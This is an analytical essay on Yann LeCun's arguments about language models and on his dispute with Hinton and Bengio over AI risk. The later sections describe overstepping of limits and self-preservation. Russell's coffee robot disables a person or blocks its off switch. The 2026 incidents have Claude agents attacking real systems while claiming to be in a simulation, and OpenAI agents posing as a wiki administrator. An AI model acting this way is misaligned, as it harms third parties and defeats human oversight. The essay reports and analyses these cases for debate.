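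The exact horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger calculated that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anything from 12 to 62 hours, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in task length. The original argument still fails despite these problems, because even a one-hour task can take many thousands of tokens.

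Performance on real work is a bigger concern. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people it timed were as new to each project as the agents were. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. He calculated that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. LeCun is therefore right that people can't yet leave these systems alone with long, messy jobs. His formula doesn't explain why, because it predicts that length alone would make them fail.

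Compounding errors are not specific to language models either, as LeWorldModel's trouble with long plans shows.

### Has a four-year-old seen more than a language model has read?

LeCun often compares the amount of text used to train a language model with the amount of visual data a small child takes in. He repeated the comparison in November 2026 with new figures, which appear in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

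| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 20–30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 TB | 60–90 TB |
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Data from the eyes | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Total visual data | about 1,150 TB | about 115 TB |
| Visual data ÷ text | about 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The child is awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and multiplying that by the data rate gives the visual total. In 2024 LeCun concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than a language model. By November 2026 he was rounding both totals to about 100 TB and calling them equal. Most of the change comes from his estimate of the eyes' data rate, which he had cut to a tenth of its earlier value. The lower rate is probably more accurate, because in 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human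 retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or 2.5 MB per second for two eyes.

LeCun concluded from both versions that text alone will never produce human-level AI. If a ratio of 50 and a ratio of 1 support that conclusion equally well, it can't depend on the number of bytes. A developer could also exceed the child's byte count just by finding more text.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 187 MB per second, but a streaming service can send it at about 0.6 MB per second because each frame is so similar to the last. Text shrinks much less. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7 billion bytes at LeCun's lower rate and learns very little from them. Counting compressed bytes wouldn't settle how much there is to learn either, because redundancy is partly what makes learning possible. Objects persist and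 fall in regular ways, so a learner can predict them, but a learner can get nothing from pure noise, which has no redundancy.

People blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they reach human-level intelligence. They also learn much of what sighted people mean by words for seeing. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who, when told to "look up", kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. She had worked out that looking means exploring with whichever sense one uses for that purpose. Her case shows that vision isn't necessary, but she could still touch things, move around and hear, so it doesn't show that text is enough.

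A lack of video doesn't seem to hold machines back either. V-JEPA 2, the video model from LeCun's former laboratory, trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it doesn't have a four-year-old's grasp of the world. The model is much smaller than a brain, and it learned from clips that people had filmed, whereas a child chooses what to look at and touch. These differences may matter more than the quantity of data.

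LeCun's remaining point is that people write down only part of what they know. Few books explain how hard to grip a wet glass, for example. That is a good reason to expect gaps in a model trained only on text. But developers now train their leading models on images as well, so the comparison is with text-only models, which they have largely stopped building.

### Does the physical world defeat prediction?

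LeCun's best argument is that a learning system should predict using descriptions that leave out whatever can't be predicted, which a model trained to reproduce every pixel can't do. In his view, science advances by finding such descriptions. LeCun and Manyika discuss the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which gives a gas's pressure P from its volume V, its temperature T and the amount of gas n (R is a constant). A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and the law works without tracking any of them. Astronomy made similar progress when people realised that the Earth orbits the Sun, because the planets' backward loops then became easy to explain.

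His mathematical claim, that there are too many possible video frames to assign probabilities to, is wrong if taken literally. There are also far too many possible passages of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible passages of 1,000 tokens. A language model never has to add them all up, because it splits the problem into small steps:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

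Each factor is the probability of one token given the ones before it. The same method works for images. A model that predicts a 224 by 224 colour image one number at a time needs about 38.5 million probabilities, instead of one for every possible image. That is slow, but researchers were generating small images this way by 2016. Diffusion models, which LeCun also describes to Manyika, avoid summing over every possible image by learning to turn a noisy image into a slightly less noisy one.

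LeCun knows that people have cut video into pieces and treated them like words, but he says that "frankly, it doesn't work that well". Experiments with I-JEPA and LeWorldModel give this some support, because performance fell when researchers made the networks predict or redraw pixels. But a method that wastes effort on details such as leaves and carpets may still be able to learn physics.

His examples of what machines can't do are also hard to interpret. He told the Seoul audience that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person could, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. The teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move, which is LeCun's point about world models. But slow progress in driving and robotics could also come from expensive hardware, a shortage of recorded actions or the serious consequences of mistakes. No JEPA model can drive a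 car like a teenager either, so the example doesn't show which approach will succeed first.

By 2026 LeCun was distinguishing between symbols and the physical world. Dina reported that at a conference in July he accepted that language models handle sequences of symbols well. According to IT之家, he explained in Seoul that programming and mathematics involve predictable sequences. That explanation seems doubtful, because if the proof of an open problem were predictable, someone would already have written it down. But a computer can check both programs and proofs, so a developer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely.

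METR's November results help to separate these explanations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that involve only text but require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models handled symbols well and struggled only with the physical world, they should do well at both tasks. Difficulty in checking answers explains these failures better. It may also explain some of the trouble with robots, since trial and error in a real kitchen is slow and causes damage. LeCun could still be right that noisy, continuous data are an additional obstacle.

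### Is predicting tokens a kind of planning?

LeCun uses "planning" to mean predicting where different sequences of actions would lead and choosing the best one, as LeWorldModel does. He told Manyika that "there's no search in a pure LLM". Such a model produces one token after another without comparing complete answers. In his 2024 slides, he also says that the network does a fixed amount of computation between input and output, however hard the question is.

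This limit applies to a single token. A network with 100 layers can perform at most 100 sequential steps before it produces a token, so it can't solve a problem that needs 1,000 sequential steps if its first token has to be the answer. But a model that first writes out its reasoning runs the whole network again for each token and can use what it has already written. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it can perform up to a million sequential steps. The model can therefore use more computation on hard questions than on easy ones, which is why developers now train models to reason at length before answering.

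A network that outputs one token at a time may still look further ahead internally. Predicting the next word of a rhyming poem is easier for a system that has already chosen the rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found activity corresponding to the word "rabbit" before the model began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The experiment shows that training on the next token can produce a network that prepares for later ones. The planning covered about ten words, so it doesn't show that a model can plan a week's work.

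LeCun's slide on planning cites a 2022 paper by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, who found that language models were bad at working out how to rearrange stacks of blocks. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems. When the researchers disguised the problems by giving the actions and objects unrelated names, it solved about 53%. It solved about 24% of longer problems, which needed at least 20 moves. A system built on token prediction had learned to do much of what LeCun said such systems couldn't, although far less reliably than a conventional planning program.

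LeCun and Manyika also discuss systems that generate many possible answers and use a second network to pick the best. LeCun accepts that this is search, but calls it "very primitive". He thinks systems should search among abstract representations instead of words, as he believes people do. He may be right that this would be more efficient, especially for movement. A robot reaching for a cup would gain little from describing each possible path in English. For software and mathematics, words and symbols are already a fairly abstract representation, so the advantage is less obvious.

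Much of this disagreement is about what "planning" means. If it means optimising actions with a separate world model, most language models don't plan. But they might still be able to do work that people need plans for, such as debugging a complicated system for many hours.

### Why LeCun rejects the term "general intelligence"

LeCun prefers not to talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) because he thinks human intelligence is "quite specialized", a phrase Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes from his talk in Paris. Evolution gave people the abilities that helped them survive, but they are so bad at some other tasks that a $30 gadget can beat them at chess. At Meta he instead used the term "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI), which became the name of his company, AMI Labs.

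He also told Manyika that no system can be completely general, and cited the "no free lunch" theorems. These state that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a learner has seen the first nineteen of twenty yes-or-no answers. For every possible list that ends in yes, there is another with the same first nineteen answers that ends in no, so any method will get the last answer right half the time on average.

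The theorems are correct, but they matter little for AI, because the patterns people care about are not spread evenly over all possibilities. For example, dropped cups will fall tomorrow as they do today. A system could fail on nearly all of the mathematically possible patterns, which are mostly random, and still outperform people at every job they do. LeCun himself told Manyika that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, and that he objects only to the word "general". His objection is therefore no reason to think language models will stop short of human abilities.

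### What counts as a language model now

In 2020 a language model was a network that had learned to predict text and did little else. Developers have since added images, tools such as search engines and programming environments, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each addition addresses one of LeCun's complaints. For example, he told Manyika that training a model on answers written by experts gets "ridiculously expensive", because there will always be more questions than experts can cover. Reinforcement learning reduces that cost when a computer can check the answers, since nobody has to write them for the model. The complaint still applies to problems whose answers a computer can't check.

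LeCun says that models which search among many answers are "no longer pure LLMs". That is a reasonable use of the term, but it makes his claim much weaker. In a May 2025 interview that Language Log transcribes, he ruled out reaching human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs". That is plausible if he means training bigger networks on more text, and the companies he criticises evidently agree, because they have added so much else. It is far more controversial if he means that systems with a language model at their core can't reach human level, and none of his four arguments establishes that.

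The claim also becomes impossible to refute if every successful addition counts as a departure from language models. LeCun can fairly reply that he asked for a major redesign and that search, checking and longer reasoning amount to one. In his Harvard slides, he did call for systems that reason and plan, but he also told researchers to "abandon generative models" and to abandon reinforcement learning, except as a fallback when planning fails. Developers kept the generative models and used much more reinforcement learning, which produced most of the progress in programming and mathematics. LeCun identified real weaknesses in the language models of 2024, but he had advised against the remedy that succeeded, at least for work with symbols.

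## Why do Hinton and Bengio fear AI when LeCun does not?

LeCun doubts that language models will reach human intelligence, but he is sure that some machine will surpass it. "We should welcome that not fear it", he wrote in his 2024 Harvard slides. Hinton and Bengio also expect machines to surpass human intelligence, but they disagree with him about whether people can control them. LeCun expects engineers to build obedient machines and to fix their mistakes along the way. Hinton and Bengio say that nobody yet knows how to build such a machine, and they worry that people will have no chance to fix some mistakes.

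### Why LeCun expects machines to obey

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence does not produce that drive "any more than horns do". LeCun's example is the orangutan, a clever animal that lives mostly alone and, he says, doesn't try to dominate others. On this view, a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in.

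He also has a design in mind, which he calls objective-driven AI. Like LeWorldModel, it would plan with a world model, choosing the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of every predicted state

The guardrail costs are fixed penalties for harm. Suppose a kitchen robot assigns a penalty of 1 to each second and 1,000 to hitting someone. The short route takes 10 seconds with a 5% predicted chance of a collision, so its expected penalty is 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60. The long route takes 30 seconds with a 0.1% chance, so its expected penalty is 31, and the robot takes the long route.

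The guardrail depends on accurate predictions. If the world model wrongly puts the chance of a collision on the short route at 1%, that route gets a score of 20 and the robot takes it, even with the guardrail in place. Searching through more plans can make this worse, because the plan with the lowest score is often one whose dangers the model has underestimated. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. That is hard to reconcile with his claim, a few slides later, that guardrails can make these systems "safe by construction".

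LeCun doesn't expect engineers to get everything right the first time. He points out that early jetliners lost wings and that engineers learned from the crashes. He wants developers to find mistakes by testing AI in sandboxes, computer systems closed off from the outside world. He also argues that people have long used laws to control entities more powerful than any individual, such as companies and governments, and that machines should be easier to control because engineers can rewrite their objectives directly. He says that if criminals got hold of a powerful AI, "the Good Guys' AI police" would stop it.

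### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks a machine can be dangerous without any drive to dominate. He, LeCun, Zador and Bengio argued about this online in 2019, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off first, and the robot is able to disable that person. Say the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%. The robot's expected rewards are then:

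| Robot's choice | No safeguard | Penalty of 0.5 for harming the person |
|---|---|---|
| Just fetch the coffee | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the person first | 1 | 0.5 |
| Block access to the off switch first | 1 | 1 |

Without a safeguard, the robot does better at its task by disabling the person, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Researchers call staying switched on an "instrumental goal", meaning one that helps achieve almost any other goal.

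LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. The table partly supports him, since any penalty above 0.01 protects the person. But that penalty doesn't stop the robot from blocking access to the switch. Zador had suggested that a robot might do something like this instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that this should be avoided too. Engineers could also penalize blocking the switch, but they would have to think of every such trick.

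Bengio later put this problem in general terms in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024). He considered a system with a goal G and an approximate set of safety rules S. If the system can easily achieve G while respecting every reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it will tend to find readings that satisfy the letter of the rules but not their spirit, as a company's lawyers do with tax law.

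LeCun's answer to such loopholes is to change the objective when a problem appears. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both were right about Facebook. The company could correct its mistake because the system had no way to resist, and they disagree about whether that will stay true of much more capable machines. Russell's toy example can't settle this, because its robot pursues only one reward, while a language model trained on human writing has picked up many human habits, including some good ones.

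### When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Bengio took a middle position in 2019. He was not certain that people could solve the problem, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He had read a draft of Russell's book on the subject and understood the argument. However, he recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

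When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, then grew more impressed over the next month or two. After GPT-4 followed in March 2023, he changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also signed an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he didn't take the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild.

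Hinton changed his mind at about the same time. Fortune (2023) reported that he left Google in May 2023 and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, gives Hinton's reasons for the change. Language models have far fewer connections than a brain but contain far more knowledge than any person has. Many copies of one model can also share what each one learns, while a physicist needs years to teach a student quantum mechanics.

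By December 2024 Hinton thought there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within 4 to 19 years, and he regretted not having worried sooner. In June, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio had found a new proof that advanced AI would be dangerous. Bengio already knew Russell's argument, but he came to expect it to matter sooner. Their change of mind is therefore better evidence that AI outpaced experts' expectations than that it will be hard to control.

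### Their case for worrying

Hinton's argument starts from the observation that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says the only good example he knows is a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to produce. He expects machines that set their own subgoals to learn that gaining control helps with nearly everything else. They might not need robots to take control if they were good enough at persuading people.

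The comparison with animals is weak by itself, because no animal was designed to serve a less intelligent one, and LeCun can say that machines will be. Hinton replies that engineers write only the learning program, while the network's behaviour comes from the data, and Bengio makes the same point. It applies to LeCun's design too, since its world model would be learned, and LeCun said in 2019 that part of the objective would also have to be trainable.

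Both also think competition will push companies to take risks. Hinton doesn't expect Google to hold back while it competes with Microsoft, or the United States to hold back while it competes with China. Bengio compares AI companies to fossil fuel companies, which profited while everyone shared the damage. LeCun's own analogy with cars supports Bengio's point. He mentioned that early cars had no seat belts, but they became standard in all new American cars only after a federal rule took effect in 1968.

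Bengio's main claim is that nobody can show how to reliably control even today's advanced systems, let alone much smarter ones. This is more modest than predicting disaster, and it is hard to dispute because LeCun's alternative exists only as small research models. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make disaster likely. Hinton accepts this, and calls it crazy to say either that everything will be fine or that machines will inevitably take over.

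Bengio replies that the success of LeCun's AI police would depend on whether attack is easier than defence. A hostile AI could prepare a biological attack in secret, and defenders would then have to find a cure while people were dying. LeCun had pointed out in 2019 that a virus can kill someone infinitely more intelligent than itself. He meant that a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable too, but the example also suggests that AI police could lose to a less intelligent attacker.

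### What they really disagree about

They disagree less about timing than one might expect. LeCun's 2024 slides put human-level AI "years to decades" away, which overlaps with Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years. Bengio said in November 2023 that he completely agreed with LeCun's timeline.

The kind of system each researcher expects matters much more. LeCun expects human-level AI to come from a design that nobody has finished, so he sees little point in worrying about language models or planning safety measures for an unknown machine. In 2019 he compared such planning to arguing about the sex of angels. Bengio thinks adding something to current methods might be enough to reach human-level AI. If Bengio is right, there is reason to worry, because LeCun's own slides describe language models as "not controllable". LeCun's confidence about safety therefore depends heavily on his forecast that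 these systems will fall short of human-level AI, and their progress since 2024 has made that forecast harder to defend.

They also disagree about how many mistakes people can make and still recover. LeCun thinks engineers can specify objectives roughly and then correct them. Bengio doubts that they will get many attempts with a machine that finds loopholes better than they do. Aircraft engineers could study a crash and redesign the wing, but this method fails if a single accident is irreversible.

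They also differ over the burden of proof. Bengio wants very strong evidence of safety before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. He tells a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 discussed whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Szilard's approach suits someone deciding what to do, though Fermi's is suitable for a scientist deciding what to publish.

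LeCun makes the serious reply that precautions can be dangerous too. He fears that rules meant to prevent extinction would leave a few companies in control of AI, and so of much of the world's information. People who share that fear have to compare the probabilities of the two dangers, because neither option is plainly safe. At the June 2023 Munk debate, LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which the physicist Max Tegmark put at about one in 100 million. Hardly any restriction would be worth its drawbacks if the risk were that low, but very severe ones would be if it were 10% to 20%, as Hinton estimates.

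Much of the remaining disagreement is about tone. LeCun told Forlini that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was "deluded" and "crazy". According to jai, a writer who sides with Hinton and Bengio, LeCun has also spoken of "professional scaremongers" and said that those terrified of AI rarely build it. The last claim is plainly wrong about Hinton and Bengio, his fellow laureates. Despite the insults, the two sides agree on some points. Bengio has called concentrated power the "number two problem" after extinction, and in 2023 he said that existing systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk.

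### From the extinction statement to SB 1047

On 30 May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun did not sign, and responded that it was premature to discuss making superhuman AI safe before anyone had a basic design for AI as clever as a dog.

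Three weeks later he and Bengio met on stage in Toronto to debate the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. Munk Debates gives victory to whichever side gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most voters still disagreed with them.

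The debate result means very little. Karl von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system failed at the end and the organisers had to collect the final votes by email. Nobody has said how many people replied. If 500 people did, chance alone could easily have shifted the result by four points.

LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. According to von Wendt's summary, Mitchell thought superhuman AI was not possible in the foreseeable future, while LeCun thought it was but expected people to keep it under control. An audience member could have voted with them for either reason.

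The argument sharpened in October 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Days later, LeCun accused the heads of leading AI companies of "fear-mongering" to get rules that would hurt their competitors. He told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to ban open research and open models. Bengio answered in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows".

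LeCun could be right about who benefits from alarm and still be wrong about the danger, because a company may profit from a true warning. According to VentureBeat, he said that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but mistaken. He also posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, as a reminder that good friends can disagree about important things.

In 2024 the three argued over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a model then contributed to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

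In a public letter, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill and called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. LeCun campaigned against it. He argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology, and that developers would stop releasing models if they were liable for what others did with them.

His objection had some force, because a company that gives a model away can't recall it, and under the bill it could still have been responsible for copies that other people had modified cheaply. But Bengio considers the inability to recall a model a reason for caution, since nobody can repair a dangerous one once it is public. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Without dismissing the danger, he objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, whether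 or not anyone used them for something risky.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real computer systems, in many cases during security tests. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

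Anthropic's first explanation was similar. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its view. In all four, testers had asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits.

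The company now judged the behaviour misaligned because the models explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems and kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. In the worst case, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with increasingly clear signs that the systems were real, that model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it recognised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

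Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goals beyond the assigned task, and it believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. LeCun is therefore right that better sandboxes would have stopped them and that these models showed no wish to dominate. Some even tried to abandon the task, which a machine determined to keep operating would be unlikely to do.

But nobody had asked the models to attack real organisations. They caused harm by pursuing an assigned goal too single-mindedly, as Russell's coffee robot does, without any ambition of their own. A leaky sandbox doesn't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access in a separate test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*,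 rejects the word "rogue" as misleading, yet describes OpenAI agents that worked together through an old wiki and posed as its administrator. Anthropic's reassuring findings are about its own models, so they don't extend to that case.

The leaks are also a problem for LeCun's own plan, which relies on testing AI in sandboxes. In 2019 he said it would take a "fantasy world" for people to be clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to omit safeguards. In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, Bengio is right that the public can't take competent engineering for granted.

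Trial and error has had some success. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident in a simulation, two newer models took the severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the original model. LeCun predicts this kind of progress, but 30% is still far too high, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. People could also survive and study these mistakes, so the improvement can't show whether trial and error would work for a mistake they couldn't survive.

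Someone can doubt language models without sharing LeCun's lack of concern. Gary Marcus has criticised them for years, but in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he concluded from the same incidents that companies should withdraw their agents until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes.

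## How have LeCun's predictions, and those of other eminent researchers, turned out?

LeCun has been good at picking methods that later succeeded, but his predictions about what language models would never do have been poor. His lack of concern about AI's dangers rests partly on such predictions.

### How to score a prediction

In March 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, LeCun's colleague at Bell Labs and a co-inventor of support vector machines, made an unusually clear prediction. He bet Larry Jackel, the head of LeCun's department, a fancy dinner that by 14 March 2005 no one "in his right mind" would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. LeCun signed as the witness. Vapnik lost, because in March 2005 banks were still using such a network to read checks.

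Few predictions are this easy to score. Doing it fairly takes five pieces of information:

- The exact words. Retellings often turn "this method won't work" into "this can't be done".
- The date. A remark about what machines can't do may be true in March and out of date by December.
- The deadline. Without one, a prediction that something will happen can't fail, and a prediction that it never will can't succeed.
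- What would count as failure, preferably stated in advance.
- What other people expected at the time. Someone who predicts what everyone already believes deserves little credit for being right.

Many of LeCun's best-known statements can't be scored by these rules. In January 2025 he said there was "absolutely no way" that language models of the type then known would reach human intelligence (PYMNTS, *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*). He gave no date, and developers change the type of model every year. Asked in 2026 whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026). No outcome could prove that answer wrong, because he said "possibly".

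Six others are specific enough to compare with events:

| LeCun's prediction | Made | Deadline | Result by December 2026 | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks are worth pursuing | 1990s and 2000s | None | Right | How much was judgement and how much luck |
| Self-supervised learning will do most of the work | December 2016 | None | Right for text, less so for video | Whether reinforcement learning will overtake it |
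| A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with its table | January 2022 | Never | Wrong | How far such knowledge helps a robot |
| No one sensible will use language models that write one token at a time | May 2023 | May 2028 | Very likely to fail | A year and a half remains |
| Generating pixels is a doomed way to model the world for action | February 2024 | None | No verdict yet | Which kind of world model will work best for robots |
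| Millions of humanoid robots won't come soon, and robotics needs world models to progress | March 2024 | None | First part right so far, second part doubtful | Whether robots can learn housework without them |

### The years of neglect

LeCun's bet on neural networks is his most impressive success, although people sometimes exaggerate how unpopular they were when he started. The *Financial Times*, quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026), said they were "practically a dead field" when he was a student in the 1980s. One reader replied that Bell Labs had still hired him, and another called the phrase an exaggeration. They have a point, since the 1986 work on backpropagation attracted a lot of interest and the NIPS conference began the following year.

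The worst neglect came later, from the mid-1990s to the late 2000s, according to the NYU Center for Data Science. LeCun himself spent much of the late 1990s on DjVu, a format for compressing scanned documents, before returning to neural networks in the early 2000s. Even in early 2012, before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that autumn, he withdrew a paper from the main computer vision conference because he thought the reviewers had dismissed the idea of learning features from data.

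LeCun deserves a lot of credit for making predictions that most of his field disagreed with. His timing is harder to score, because his group correctly wrote in 1998 that the advantage of neural networks would grow with the size of datasets, but didn't say when other researchers would notice. LeCun and Manyika discuss how quickly the change eventually came, with nearly every speech recognition system on phones switching to neural networks within eighteen months of the first papers showing an improvement.

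### The cake

In a keynote at NIPS in December 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. He said "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). In 2019 he replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised".

LeCun based the proportions on how much information each method gives the network. In *A Path to AI*, slides from the following month, LeCun (2017) estimated that a reward provides a few bits once in a while, a human label 10 to 10,000 bits, and the next frames of a video millions of bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A network that has to predict more can usefully train more weights.

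LeCun credited this reasoning to Hinton, who had been making a similar argument since the late 1970s. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so a person would need to learn about 100,000 numbers per second to set them all. That much information could come from the senses but not from a teacher or rewards.

This forecast was bold in 2016, when nearly all commercial systems learned from human labels and DeepMind had just used reinforcement learning to beat one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind researchers responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley, showed the picture in a 2017 talk and presented a way to get more from each reward. If a robot arm pushes a puck to the wrong place, the program treats that place as the goal, so the failed attempt becomes a successful example of reaching it.

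LeCun was right about the main point. Within two years, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT had shown that a network could learn a great deal by predicting missing text, and every leading language model since has begun its training that way. He was less accurate about the details. The official NeurIPS abstract of his keynote, *Predictive Learning*, mentions text, but in his slides he concentrated on video and called generative adversarial networks "extremely promising". The breakthrough did not come from those networks. It came mainly from text, which he had not expected.

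Reinforcement learning, the cherry in LeCun's analogy, has also grown. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI reported using about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on the initial training. By LeCun's own measure, the amount of information the network receives, the initial training (the cake) still provides far more. If each token of a 10,000-token document provides 2 bits of new information, the document provides 20,000 bits, while a 10,000-token attempt at a problem that a computer marks right or wrong provides at most one. But that one bit may be more useful, because it shows whether the model's reasoning worked. LeCun never said whether "bulk" meant information, computing power or usefulness, so later developments can't fully settle whether his forecast was right.

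### The object on the table

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no machine could learn enough about the world from text alone. His example was an object on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object obviously moves with it, but LeCun believed that no text explains this. He said that even a "GPT-5000" was "never going to learn about this".

This is the clearest failure on the list. Text-only models could answer the question by the end of that year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the prediction in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as an example of experts underestimating language models.

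LeCun's premise was also wrong, because physics textbooks do explain what happens to an object on a table when the table moves. Friction can accelerate the object at up to μg, where μ measures how well the two surfaces grip and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.4, the object moves with the table as long as the table accelerates at less than 0.4 × 9.8 = 3.9 metres per second squared. If the table accelerates faster than that, the object slips, which is how the tablecloth trick works. So a model trained on text about friction can give a better answer than "it moves too".

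Later models may have read the interview itself, so a fair test should change the details, for example to a sleeping cat on a skateboard. Describing a push is also different from catching a glass as it slides. That difference matters for robots, but LeCun's prediction was about text, and he was wrong that the information was missing from it.

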